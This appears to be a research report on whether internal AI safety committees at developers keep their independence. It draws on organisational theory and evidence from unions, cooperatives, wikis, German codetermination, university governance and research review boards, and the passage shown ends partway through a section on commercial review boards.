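# Do internal safety committees at AI developers keep their independence over time?

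## What these committees are and how independence can be judged

An internal safety committee is a standing body that an AI developer sets up to review or decide safety questions, such as whether to release a new model, whether its safeguards are good enough, or whether to halt training. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several smaller developers have set up such bodies, which range from committees of directors and meetings of senior executives to a trust that elects part of a company's board.

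A safety committee has to act years after a company founds it, under different pressures. By then the company usually has more investors, more employees with shares and more competitors. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts that Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's release. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing. A committee that worked well in a small research company may find it much harder to hold back a product if a stock market listing depends on it.

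In this report, a committee is independent if it can reach and act on a judgement that management dislikes without losing seats, information or powers as a result.

### Four kinds of body

These committees operate within company law, which treats ordinary companies and nonprofits differently. In an ordinary company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which oversees the business and can replace the chief executive. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors owe their duties to its stated purpose, and as a rule only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. OpenAI started as a nonprofit, later created for-profit subsidiaries to raise money, and kept the nonprofit as their parent.

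Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Such a company is run for profit, but its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and a public benefit named in its charter. This allows directors to favour safety but does little to compel them. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, Delaware law lets shareholders sue over the public purpose only if they hold at least 2% of the shares, or $2 million worth, and the courts defer heavily to the directors' judgement. People outside the company have no right to sue over that purpose.

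Developers have built four kinds of safety body within these forms.

- A board committee is a group of directors who take charge of one subject for the full board. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, created in May 2024, is the best-known example.
- An executive council consists of managers who review safety questions as part of their jobs, like Google DeepMind's Responsibility and Safety Council.
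- An outside advisory board brings in people who do not work for the company and asks for their opinion. Google announced one with eight members in 2019, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, and closed it a week later.
- A trust that elects directors works at one remove: the trustees choose directors, and the directors oversee the company. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is the only prominent case among AI developers.

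Developers rarely describe these committees in the documents that set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria. On having a board committee that oversees AI risk, OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%, and nine of the twelve scored 10% or less. On having a risk committee of managers, only the Emirati company G42 scored well. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a developer may run a serious committee without mentioning it or describe one that hardly meets.

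### Five things an outsider can check

Outsiders cannot sit in on the meetings. They can read charters, membership lists and press reports, and put five questions to them:

1. Who appoints the members, and who can remove them?
2. Who are the members?
3. What may the body stop?
4. What information and staff does it have?
5. Has it ever used its powers?

The answers concern either formal authority, which is what a charter, contract or law allows the body to do, or exercised authority, which is what the body is publicly known to have done. This distinction matters throughout the report.

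Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023), in *How to design an AI ethics board*, discuss design choices that correspond to most of these questions. They favour a board that picks its own later members, because a company that picks them can steer the board over time. They would allow members to be removed only by a special majority and for a special reason, such as a breach of the code of conduct, and never for the substance of a decision.

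Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, criticize the same arrangement from the investors' side. They write that OpenAI and Anthropic raise billions from profit-seeking investors but let self-appointed individuals decide how much profit to give up, a tension they think may prove unmanageable. In their view, this risk can explain why Anthropic adopted what they call a "kill switch", a provision that lets a supermajority of investors remove these guardians. Whether or not they are right, appointment and removal need to be judged separately, because investors may still be able to remove trustees who choose their own successors.

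One rough way to judge independence from a committee's membership is the co-option share, the fraction of members who joined after the current chief executive took office. If three of four members did, the share is 75%. The idea is that these members are more likely to owe their places to the chief executive. The measure works badly for young companies. If a founder sets up a committee while running the company and fills it with new people, the share starts at 100% and stays there until the founder leaves, so one has to find out who chose the members.

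A committee's power to stop something depends first on whether its decisions are binding. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can override the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Even binding decisions of this kind rest on a contract, and the worst legal consequence of ignoring one is liability for breach. Members without a veto still have some leverage, since they can publish their view or resign in protest. Procedural rules also matter. A high quorum or a large required majority makes a committee less likely to act, and a committee that can meet only at the company's request will be of little use in an emergency.

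The company supplies most of a committee's information, and it may withhold some, delay it or bury the important part in a long document. Time and money also limit a committee. The ethics board of Axon, a maker of police equipment, had two official meetings a year. Meta's Oversight Board had an annual budget of $20 million, which Meta paid into a trust several years ahead. Paying ahead matters because a company that renews funding each year can use the renewal to put pressure on the committee.

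Whether a committee has used its powers is the hardest of the five questions to judge, although it sounds the most decisive. A committee that has never stopped a release may be controlled by management, but it may also have settled its objections in private or had no cause to object. The lack of a refusal is therefore only weak evidence that a committee isn't independent, though the evidence is stronger if members who disagreed with management have also left. A public refusal would be strong evidence of independence if the same members were still serving a year later and still receiving the same reports.

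### Schuett's case for internal audit

Other industries' standard answer to the information problem is internal audit, and Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that AI developers should adopt it. An internal audit team works inside the company and evaluates whether risk management, controls and governance work as they should. It reports to the board of directors, usually to the board's audit committee, and is organisationally independent of senior management.

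Schuett uses the Three Lines Model, which is popular in finance for dividing up responsibility for risk. The staff who build and sell the product are the first line and are responsible for its risks. Risk and compliance staff are the second line, and they support and challenge the product staff. Internal audit is the third line, and it stays out of operations so that it can tell the board whether the whole arrangement works.

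The argument starts with a part-time director. She is responsible for overseeing risk, but nearly everything she knows about it comes from executives, who may tell her what they think she wants to hear. A chief risk officer tells her how large the risk is. The head of internal audit tells her how far to trust that report, for example by pointing out a flaw in its method.

This problem is acute at AI developers, where the people who evaluate a model during training are often the people who built it, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly. Most large developers had promised, in some form, to pause if their safeguards fell short, but a pause is extremely costly, so everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff discuss test results, interview those staff and check whether the company follows its own safety framework.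 They could also give whistleblowers a contact who does not report to their managers. Schuett cites OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when directors who had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them. He adds that it is difficult to tell what an audit team would have changed.

Schuett acknowledges that auditors slow things down and that few people know both auditing and AI. A footnote raises an older worry about external audit, that being seen to undergo an audit can matter more to an organisation than the substance of it. His most relevant warning here is that senior management can capture the auditors. They are formally independent, but Schuett writes that senior managers often find informal ways to exert influence, and that every internal audit function has to keep working at its independence. He therefore also wants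 outside checks from external auditors, independent red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and ethics boards.

Safety committees and internal auditors depend on each other. A committee needs auditors because it cannot fully trust what management sends it, and the auditors need a committee that will protect them from pressure by management. If management has captured the committee, honest audit reports go to people who will not act on them, and if it has captured the auditors, a willing committee acts on bad information. Internal audit therefore strengthens a board that is already fairly independent, and probably does little for one that is not.

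Few developers have tried internal audit. Using public information, Schuett found no frontier developer that seemed to have an internal audit function. Stelling and colleagues later scored seven of their twelve companies, including OpenAI and Meta, at 0% on internal audit of AI risk. Microsoft scored highest at 50%, but it was unclear whether its auditors would examine the risks themselves or only check whether staff had followed procedure.

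### Technical members and outside members

Arguments about who should sit on these committees tend to treat two distinctions as one: whether a member has training in AI research or AI safety, and whether the member is an insider, meaning someone who works for the developer, executives included. A member needs that training to read an evaluation report and notice what is missing, but what they risk by saying so depends on whether they work for the developer.

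| | Works for the developer | Does not work for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained in AI research or AI safety** | Can find the flaw, and knows where to look; objecting may cost a job and shares | Can find the flaw and object at less cost, unless research money or access depends on the developer |
| **Trained in something else** | Relies on colleagues for the technical judgement and on the company for a living | Free to object, but has to take most of the technical picture from management |

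Committee members can be insiders or outsiders, with technical or other backgrounds, and most of these combinations are easy to find in practice. When OpenAI announced its committee's new line-up in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the chair was Zico Kolter, an outside technical expert who ran the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Another member, Nicole Seligman, was an outsider with a legal background who had been general counsel of Sony. G42's Frontier AI Governance Board consists of four of the company's own officers, including its general counsel.

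Expert control means that technical specialists hold most of the seats or make the decisions in practice. As the table shows, it can raise or lower independence, so judging a committee's independence requires knowing who pays its experts as well as how many it has. If a company replaces outside lawyers with its own research managers, expert control rises and independence most likely falls. If it replaces executives with university researchers, both rise.

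*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* adds a reason to worry about technical insiders. It argues that AI companies shielded their boards from shareholders but overlooked "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large stakes in future profits. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, employees threatened to leave en masse for Microsoft, and he was back within days. A senior researcher with shares is both an expert and a superstakeholder. But the scarcity of talent can also favour safety, because a threat to resign over a dangerous release would hurt a company most if it came from researchers who are hard to replace. Insiders also get information more easily. These opposing effects make the top left cell of the table the least predictable of the four.

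### Three rival expectations

One expectation is that these committees will be captured, meaning that they will come to serve the people they were set up to check. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call a general version of this "amoral drift". In their model, a public company that accepts lower profits for a social aim invites a takeover by someone who will drop the aim. Small shareholders sell because each knows that their own vote will not decide the outcome. Directors who want to stay in control therefore drop the aim before a bidder can. The Harvard Law Review chapter applies the prediction to private AI companies, with superstakeholders in place of the hostile bidder.

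If this is right, we would expect members who object to leave, management to help choose their successors, powers to go unused and public descriptions to grow vaguer. Stelling and colleagues found a case of vaguer wording at Google DeepMind, which named three councils in one version of its safety framework and only an "appropriate governance function" in the next. They caution that such a change may affect only the public document.

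A second view is that experts gain control as models become more complicated, because members who cannot judge the evidence defer to those who can, whatever the voting rules. If so, one would expect specialists to gain seats, or generalists to keep theirs but stop disagreeing. Such deference leaves little public evidence, so it is harder to test for than capture.

The third expectation is that a committee's powers become firmer as rules accumulate. In May 2024 OpenAI asked its committee to make recommendations (OpenAI, 2024), and by September the committee, along with the full board, had authority to delay a release. Fortune (2025) reported in November that the involvement of regulators in California and Delaware had made Kolter's position more significant. California's SB-53, a law on large AI developers, allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own published framework.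 Fan and Nguyen, two law professors, would go further and amend corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

The weakness in the argument that safety commitments harden over time is that a company writes its own framework, so it can reduce its exposure by promising less or by changing "will" to "may". A legal duty to have a committee would also not determine who sits on it.

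These expectations can come true at the same time. A committee might gain a legal veto in the same year that management fills its last independent seat, and its charter would then look stronger than ever. Exercised authority must therefore count for more than formal authority in telling the expectations apart, even though there are far fewer instances of it to observe.

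## What unions, cooperatives and other self-governing organisations showed, from 1911 on

AI safety committees have existed for only a few years, too short a time to show how they change over time. Political parties, unions, cooperatives and universities have governed themselves for much longer, and scholars have argued for over a century about whether a small group always ends up in charge of them.

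The classic statement of the case is *Political Parties* (1911) by Robert Michels, a German-born sociologist. He wanted to explain why a few leaders ran socialist parties that demanded democracy for everyone else. His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, to which he had belonged from 1902 to 1907. It was the first socialist party in the world with a million members, according to Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024).

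### Michels's argument and the place of experts in it

The argument begins with size. Hundreds of thousands of members cannot meet in one hall or settle daily business by vote, so they choose delegates and later hire full-time editors, treasurers and organisers. At first these people carry out the members' instructions.

Officials then learn budgets, law, parliamentary procedure and how to run a newspaper on the job, while the members, who have other jobs, learn none of this. After some years the party would struggle to replace its officials even if it wanted to. Michels gave a chapter to the professional leaders' "indispensability" and to the "formal and real incompetence of the mass", according to the table of contents reproduced by the bookseller TextbookRush.

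Most members also have little wish to govern. Few come to meetings, many are glad to leave the work to others, and they feel grateful to leaders who have fought for them. A delegate who wins re-election a few times comes to hold the office by custom. The leaders control the party's money and press, so a challenger has to reach the members through channels the incumbents run. A metalworker who has become a party official does not want to go back to the factory, and he starts to care more about the party's survival than about the aims it was supposed to serve.

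Michels summed up his argument as "Who says organization says oligarchy". The encyclopedia entry *Michels, Robert*, which quotes the line, stresses that he was dissatisfied with explanations based on leaders' motives and emphasised the constraints of organisation instead. If he was right, choosing people of good character helps much less than one would hope, because decent officials would also become hard to replace.

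Michels had already claimed in 1911 that experts gain control. In his account, leaders rule largely because they can do things that the members can't. Delegates become experts and then become the management, so expert control and capture by management are stages of one process. At an AI developer, one can happen without the other, because the people who understand the models may not be the people who run the company, and the two groups may want different things.

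Michels overstated his conclusion by calling it an iron law. Jacobin's critique concedes that professional functionaries at least tend to dominate large parties. This weaker claim is more useful because it allows us to ask what speeds up or slows down the tendency.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith made a similar argument about large companies in *The New Industrial State* (1967). He held that power had passed from shareholders to the "technostructure", his term for everyone who brings specialised knowledge to a company's group decisions, from engineers and planners to lawyers and sales specialists. A complicated product takes years to develop and requires more knowledge than any one person has. By the time a proposal reaches the board, many specialists have settled its details. A director who wants to change it has to overrule people who know far more about it, so the board mostly approves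 what it receives.

Galbraith argued that the specialists keep their autonomy only while the company earns enough, because losses bring in bankers and shareholders who ask questions. He relied mostly on illustrations, and the hostile takeovers of the 1980s showed that owners could regain control of a company quite suddenly. By his own reasoning, the specialists at an AI developer that needs billions in new capital every year should be less secure than those at a profitable one. His account of how a board loses control doesn't depend on the history of takeovers, though. A safety committee could formally keep a full veto but only ever see proposals that the staff have already made very hard to refuse.

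### Printers and cooperatives that held out

The best-known exception to Michels's account is the International Typographical Union, the American printers' union that Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman studied in *Union Democracy* (1956). Two organised parties competed in its elections, and officers who lost gave up their posts. The three sociologists thought most unions fitted Michels's description fairly well, so they looked for what made the printers different.

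*Union Democracy* (1956), a study of the International Typographical Union, found several conditions that supported one another and helped to preserve the union's two-party system. Neither party was strong enough to crush the other. The local branches were older than the national union and had kept much of their autonomy, which gave opponents of the national officers a base. Printers earned good wages, and union officials did not earn much more, so a defeated officer could return to the trade without a large loss of income. Night shifts and other odd hours led printers to spend time together outside work, in clubs and sports leagues that the union leadership did not control, where they learned to organise and to argue about union politics.

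No group took permanent control of the union over several decades, but hardly any of this was due to rules that another organisation could copy. The condition that carries over most easily to a safety committee is that officials could return to their old jobs without losing much. An outside member with a secure university post is in roughly the printer's position, while an executive whose salary and shares come from the developer is much closer to Michels's metalworker.

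Writing on the decline of worker cooperatives, which are owned by the people who work in them, goes back further. Storey, Basterretxea and Salaman (2014), in *Managing and resisting 'degeneration' in employee-owned businesses*, trace it to Beatrice Webb, who surveyed British cooperatives in 1891. She found that most failed commercially and that the survivors "degenerated" by hiring workers without making them members, selling shares to outsiders and leaving more and more to the managers. Albert Meister later divided the process into four stages, from enthusiasm and decisions in a general assembly to total control by managers. Eric Batstone, using data on French cooperatives, agreed about the early decline but found a "resurgence of democracy" after it. Garcia and McLachlan (2025), in *Worker cooperative regeneration*, describe the degeneration thesis as prevalent in writing on cooperatives.

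Cornforth (1995), in *Patterns of Cooperative Management*, studied four British cooperatives and concluded that degeneration "is not inevitable". All four had started in the 1970s as small groups in which everyone decided everything, and they had grown by the mid-1980s, when he did the research. GEO's *Degeneration and Regeneration in Worker Cooperatives* (2019) reports that three of the four were managing the growth without giving up their democratic principles. Cornforth thought that a cooperative needs some elected representatives once it reaches 15 to 20 members, and that members keep control after this point only if they work at it, through shared training, regular reviews and job rotation.

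Job rotation could prevent leaders from becoming indispensable, which is a step in Michels's argument. If several people have done the accounts, nobody can rule by being the only one who understands them. GEO reports that all the successful cooperatives in the study used job rotation. Cornforth worried less about formal managers than about informal elites, who manage without anyone acknowledging it and therefore answer to nobody. In *Challenging the Degeneration Thesis*, Langmead likewise credits democratic practice with helping three small British cooperatives resist decline. The practice she describes is a continual effort to align individual and collective aims.

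These findings are encouraging but rest on very few cases. Cornforth also chose "relatively long-standing and successful" cooperatives, so his sample excluded those that had already failed or converted. Four cases over about a decade can show that organisations can avoid decline for a while, but not how often they do.

### Eroski and John Lewis

Storey and colleagues studied two far larger organisations. Eroski, a Spanish supermarket group, is the largest member of Mondragon, a federation of cooperatives that began in the Basque Country. The John Lewis Partnership is a British retailer whose founder placed his shares in a trust for the employees.

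Across the Mondragon group, the share of workers who were members fell from 86% in 1991 to 29.5% in 2007. Eroski's figures show how that share can fall without any member losing the right to vote.

| Eroski | 2000 | 2008 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative working members | 6,321 | 8,426 | 8,463 |
| All employees | 18,188 | 52,705 | 41,834 |
| Members as a share of employees | 34.8% | 16.0% | 20.2% |

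Eroski's membership grew by about a third between 2000 and 2011. The group had decided in the 1990s that expanding through cooperatives was too slow and complicated, and it bought conventional supermarket chains instead. Members kept all their rights, but most of the company's workers had none. The members' share of the workforce recovered after 2008, mainly because the group shed about 10,000 employees who had no ownership stake. The number of members was almost the same in 2011 as in 2008. Membership grew again in 2012, when 4,142 employees of two subsidiaries became full members.

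The most useful evidence for judging safety committees concerns Eroski's governing council, a body of about a dozen people with fixed seats that oversees the managers. Consumers hold half of the seats and workers the other half. Any working member can stand for election, but middle managers held five of the six worker seats before a reform in 2012, and store managers held all six after it. People interviewed by Storey and colleagues said the task was so complex that ordinary workers tended not to stand and their colleagues tended not to choose them. This is an example of Michels's point about competence.

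Eroski closely monitored nominations for the consumer seats on its council for fear of letting in "enemies", and it gave some of those seats to outside directors, most of them managers of other Mondragon cooperatives. According to the interviewees, these directors were nonetheless often the most critical members of the council, perhaps because they understood the business and did not depend on Eroski for their careers.

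John Lewis had built senior posts into its structure to check and criticise management. Over about a decade, the company cut these posts from five to one. One manager told the researchers, "Now we are very clear that management make the decisions".

In both companies, managers gained influence over about ten years. Bad news did the most to slow them. Storey and colleagues found that long commercial success made members passive, because they took good results as proof of good management, and that Eroski's troubles after 2008 brought people back to meetings. If safety oversight works in the same way, a committee is most likely to lose influence during a run of successful releases and to regain it after an accident, when it is too late to prevent the harm.

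Storey and colleagues are more hopeful. They conclude that neither company is fully democratic or oligarchic, and that the continuing contest between the two tendencies is healthy. But they heard this mainly from managers, 25 at John Lewis and eight at Eroski, along with Eroski's former president. Managers have good reason to say they worry about democracy. The count of council seats doesn't depend on what they said, and it supports a less hopeful conclusion.

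### Oligarchy in 683 wikis

Readers of case studies may suspect that the cases were chosen to fit the conclusion. *Laboratories of Oligarchy* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) avoided this problem by testing Michels's theory on a whole population of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Wikis are websites that volunteers write and edit together. They should be among the organisations most likely to escape oligarchy, because anyone can join and a community can appoint as many administrators as it likes at no cost.

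Shaw and Hill started with all 76,473 wikis created on Wikia before April 2010. They kept the 1% with the most contributors and dropped those with corrupted data, which left 683. They then split each wiki's history into weeks and tested whether three things happen as a wiki gains contributors: it becomes less likely to appoint a new administrator, its administrators do more of the work on the pages where the community makes its rules, and they more often reverse, or "revert", the edits of experienced contributors. They used these reverts as a proxy for a conflict of interest. To avoid counting the removal of spam, they included only reverts of editors who had at least five accepted edits and no more than a quarter of their edits reverted.

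The answer to all three questions was yes, after the researchers allowed for the wiki's age, its number of pages and administrators, and how busy it was that week. The odds of appointing a new administrator were about 14% lower for each doubling in the number of contributors (an odds ratio of 0.81 per one-unit rise in the natural logarithm).

The other two effects are much smaller than the paper's wording suggests. Shaw and Hill write that 1% more accounts went with 3% more rule-page edits by administrators and 5% more reverts of experienced editors. But their coefficients are 0.025 and 0.045, and both sides of the equation are in logarithms, so the increases are about 0.03% and 0.05%. Doubling the number of accounts would bring roughly 2% more of those edits and 3% more of those reverts. Shaw and Hill do say elsewhere in the paper that the effects amount to fractions of an edit per week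 for a typical wiki, and that contributors might not feel them as a stark shift.

The finding about new administrators is the best supported. For example, the numbers of contributors and edits on Seattle Wiki, a site about the city, kept growing from late 2004 to 2010, but the site appointed no administrators after late 2005. Founding groups thus kept the formal posts, which could happen without anyone planning it or changing a rule. The pattern emerged quickly, since the median wiki in the sample was less than four years old.

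Shaw and Hill do not know what slowed oligarchy in the wikis that stayed more democratic, and they leave the question to further research. Piotr Konieczny had earlier studied how Wikipedia makes decisions and found many factors that prevented or slowed oligarchy there. The two results are compatible, since Wikipedia is one unusually large and well-known case and Shaw and Hill's result is an average across 683 wikis.

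### Whether minority seats with votes change decisions

Of these organisations, only Eroski reserved seats for a group that the majority might prefer to ignore, its consumers. German company law reserves seats for workers on a large scale. Under codetermination, workers' representatives vote alongside shareholders' representatives on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Many companies have to give workers a third of the seats. Safety advocates with one or two seats on an AI developer's board would similarly have a real vote but no majority.

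The effect of such seats is hard to measure because companies with worker directors differ from others in many ways. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, 2021) used a reform that abolished the one-third rule for stock corporations founded after August 1994 but kept it for older ones. Companies founded shortly before and after that date are otherwise much alike, so a lasting difference between them is probably due to the seats. As a further check, the economists looked at limited liability companies, which the reform did not affect.

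Jäger and colleagues found no effect of worker representation on German company boards on wages, the wage structure or the share of profits that workers received. They also found no larger effect in industries where few workers had a collective agreement and wages varied widely, which weakens the objection that the result only reflects German unions and employers settling wages outside the boardroom.

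Investment did rise, which surprised many economists. According to Jäger and colleagues, companies with worker directors had long-term capital stocks 40 to 50 percent larger than companies without them. A standard theory predicts that owners invest less when workers have more power, since workers can demand a share of the returns once the money is spent. An earlier version of the paper also reported less outsourcing, but the published abstract leaves this result out.

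Jäger, Noy and Schoefer reviewed the wider evidence in *What Does Codetermination Do?* (2022) and found that codetermination had either no effect or small positive effects on workers and companies. One explanation they give is that the laws grant workers little authority, since a third of the votes can't defeat a united majority.

So minority seats can change decisions, but there is no sign that they change those where the two sides' interests most clearly conflict, such as wages, which come directly out of shareholders' profits. Buying more machinery can suit both sides, and worker directors may have made it easier by passing on information or by making the company's promises more believable, though the studies don't show which. This suggests that a safety minority on a developer's board would have some influence over testing budgets or security, where a good argument may persuade the majority,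 but little over whether to delay a valuable product. The shareholders' side kept control throughout, and the workers' side kept its seats because the law protected those seats.

### What professors kept and what they lost

In universities, unlike in Michels's party, the ordinary members are the experts. If technical knowledge alone brought control, professors should have gained power over their administrators as research became more specialised. The American Association of University Professors (AAUP) has data on this question going back fifty years.

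*The 2021 AAUP Shared Governance Survey* (AAUP, 2021) was sent to faculty senate leaders at 585 four-year colleges and universities, and 68% of them answered. They rated who made decisions in 29 areas on a five-step scale from administrative dominance, where the administration decides alone with at most token consultation, to faculty dominance, where the faculty does the same. The survey asked about the authority each side exercised in practice, not the formal authority it held under written rules.

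Professors had the most control over the matters closest to their own expertise. They had the main or sole say over grades at 99.1% of institutions, over their own department's curriculum at 76%, over the whole institution's curriculum at 60% and over the creation of new programmes at 31%. Administrators dominated decisions on budgets at 63.3% of institutions, on buildings at 71.8% and on salaries at 54.0%.

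The association had sponsored similar surveys in 1971 and 2001, and twelve of the areas appear in all three. Professors gained authority over departmental curricula, tenure and the choice of department heads throughout the half-century. Their authority over budgets, the allocation of teaching posts and the choice of deans grew until 2001 and then declined. By the latest survey, their authority over budgets and posts was at or below its 1971 level.

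These findings are more mixed than the common complaint that administrators have taken over the universities suggests. They are also somewhat uncertain, since the 2021 survey used a different scale and reworded some of the questions, and all the answers came from faculty leaders. They may also overstate the faculty's influence, because the researchers replaced fifteen institutions where full-time administrators chaired every committee and they could find nobody suitable to ask.

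The faculty's say over salaries grew between 1971 and 2001 and has held since. Unions seem to have helped, because the growth came as collective bargaining spread. But in 2021, institutions with faculty unions differed from the rest in only seven of the 29 areas.

Over roughly twenty years, the experts thus kept the decisions that needed their knowledge and lost the ones about money and posts. A similar division could arise at an AI developer. Researchers would decide whether an evaluation was sound, while executives decided how many people run evaluations and when the product ships, and both groups could truthfully say they were in charge of safety.

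The survey also shows how easy it is to miscount experts. It classes deans and provosts as administrators even if they hold a professorship. Many of them were once ordinary professors, as Michels's officials were once ordinary workers. Someone counting experts by their qualifications would include them as experts in power, but the faculty would very likely disagree.

### Where the likeness to a safety committee fails

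Most of these organisations are large and elect their leaders, whereas a safety committee is a small, appointed group, so only some of the lessons apply.

Michels's theory depends on a membership too large to meet together. A committee of five can meet whenever it likes and doesn't need to delegate its discussions. It is also far below the size at which Cornforth thought direct democracy begins to fail, so the part of the theory about crowds hardly applies. But the company keeps growing while the committee stays the same size, so its members depend more and more on summaries that employees write for them. The part of the theory about knowledge therefore applies to committees at least as well as to parties.

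A bigger difference is that the printers could vote their officers out, and the two parties gave them someone else to vote for. The people a safety committee is meant to protect have no vote on its members, so the committee lacks the main thing that kept the printers' union democratic. Michels warned about union officers whom the members couldn't remove. On a safety committee, however, independence requires that the chief executive can't remove members, although the same security would protect a member who was lazy or wrong.

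Michels also describes how delegates become a ruling group where none existed before. A safety committee is under a ruling group from its first day, usually one that created and funds it. The committee may therefore never lose independence gradually. Management could prevent it from being independent at the start by choosing agreeable members, and a researcher looking for gradual change would then find none.

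Of the bodies in this section, Eroski's council and the German supervisory boards are most like AI developers' internal safety committees, because they are small and exist to oversee managers. But workers elect their own representatives to them. Research review boards and the boards of ordinary companies are a closer match, because their members mostly owe their seats to the institution they check.

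## What happened to review boards, board committees and safety offices, 1970s to 2024

For decades, some organisations have had appointed bodies that can stop the organisation's work. An American university cannot begin a drug trial on people until a review board approves it, and most of that board's members usually work for the university. Listed companies have audit committees, and NASA and Boeing have had safety staff whose objections could delay a launch or an aircraft. The organisation these people check also appoints them and often pays their salaries, so they are a closer comparison for an AI safety committee than the elected union officers Michels had in mind.

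### Research review boards and their outsiders

In 1974, Congress required review boards for federally supported medical research. Two years earlier, the Associated Press had revealed that the US Public Health Service had for decades not offered penicillin to men with syphilis in a study at Tuskegee. The Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, describes the current rules in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023). A board needs at least five members, and members may not review a study in which they have a conflicting interest. If a study carries more than minimal risk, a majority of the board, including at least one non-scientist, must meet to review it, and the board must review it again at least once a year. The board can approve the study, require changes or reject it, and federal regulations forbid university officials to approve a study that the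 board has rejected.

The rule on outsiders is much looser. At least one member of a review board must have mainly non-scientific concerns, and at least one must have no tie to the institution, personally or through immediate family. The psychiatrist Robert Klitzman notes in *Institutional Review Board Community Members* that an office of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, decided that one person can fill both roles. A board can therefore lawfully consist of four scientists from the university and one outsider who fills both roles.

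Klitzman interviewed 46 review board chairs, administrators and members between 2007 and 2009. Many were unsure who the community members should be or whom they represented, and boards often found them by word of mouth. One community member had previously run her board's office and then chaired the board. While serving as a community member, she also managed the office of a research company whose studies the board reviewed. A community member on another board was a retired research director. Such people know the subject and may be excellent reviewers, but they come from the research world themselves.

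The Commonwealth Fund sponsored a national survey of medical school faculty. Among those who had recently served on a review board, 94% had also conducted research in the previous three years, and 47% had worked as consultants to industry.

### Who speaks at the meetings

Medical review boards assign each study to one or more reviewers, who read the file closely and report to the rest of the board. Lidz, Simon and colleagues (2012), in *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards*, recorded 17 meetings at large medical research centres to learn what the members from outside the institution did. These community members were seldom the primary reviewer and were hesitant to take the role. As second or third reviewers, they took less part than other members in the same position. They took a much larger part in discussing studies they had not been assigned to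 review, and there they talked mostly about the information for patients in the consent form.

Most of the scientists also said little. *The Silent Majority*, a study of meetings at eight of the 25 academic medical centres with the most NIH funding, found that chairs and primary reviewers contributed substantially and other members contributed little. The paper concludes that smaller boards might work equally well. Its data also suggest that members have little influence unless they are given the file to review. On an AI safety committee, the chair's choice of who studies the evaluation results in detail could therefore matter as much as the choice of members.

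Sengupta and Lo surveyed 32 outside or non-scientist members of 11 review boards for *The roles and experiences of nonaffiliated and non-scientist members*. Of these members, 94% reported positive experiences with the scientists, but 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by them, even though more than 70% of the members held advanced degrees and their average service was over eight years.

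Non-scientists on review boards are not always intimidated. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that non-scientists on the boards NIH runs for its own research said they contributed actively and felt that others listened. Even on these boards, nearly three-quarters of the non-scientists thought their primary duty was to review the consent document, according to *Nonscientist IRB Members at the NIH*.

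*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) covers 38 studies from around the world and found repeated reports of scientists dominating the discussion. One of the studies compared non-scientists on ethics boards with members of community advisory boards. The non-scientists saw themselves as lacking expertise, while the advisory board members considered themselves experts on their own communities. Outsiders may do better when given a subject of their own than when asked to comment generally on other people's science.

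Scientists come close to controlling review boards, at least on scientific questions, although the law has always required at least one non-scientist member. They probably had this control from the start, because the boards began largely as a form of peer review. The recorded meetings cover too short a period to show whether it grew over time.

### Members' ties to industry

The evidence of change over time is better for conflicts of interest. Eric Campbell of Massachusetts General Hospital and his colleagues surveyed board members at medical schools and hospitals in 2005 and again in 2014. The Scientist's *More Transparency in IRB-Industry Ties* reports that the share of members with a tie to industry did not change. But according to MDedge's *IRB members and industry relationships*, 80% of members with a conflict told the board about it in 2014, up from 55% in 2005, and 68% always left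 the room for the discussion, up from 38%. Yet a quarter said they had voted on a study in which they had a conflict, which the regulations forbid.

On this measure, these boards did not move towards capture over the nine years. If anything, conduct improved while members' interests stayed the same, which is encouraging for committees that cannot find enough qualified people without ties. But members reported their own behaviour, and a stricter norm may change what people admit as well as what they do. The two surveys also may not have reached the same people.

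Review board members can declare a consulting fee more easily than loyalty to a colleague. *Members of the Same Club* (Klitzman, 2011) found that members may want to help or compete with a colleague whose study they are reviewing, and may favour a study because their institution stands to gain from it. Members often decided for themselves whether to withdraw. An AI company's research managers would have the same difficulty judging a colleague's model, even if none of them held shares.

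### When review became a business

One remedy is to move review outside the institution, and American drug research has done this for many studies. Boards that belong to no research institution and charge for their reviews handled 25% of the research under new drug applications in 2012 and 48% in 2021, according to GAO. The pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure by closing university research, but the share had been growing for years because drug companies were funding more trials and wanted quick answers. Federal policy also encouraged trials with many sites to use one board, and regulators made clear that a hospital would not be liable for an outside board's mistakes.

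Private equity firms then bought up the outside boards. By 2021 two companies owned by such firms, WCG and Advarra, reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to outside boards. Two outside boards told GAO that approval took about three weeks, while two boards at research institutions said it took about 18 weeks.

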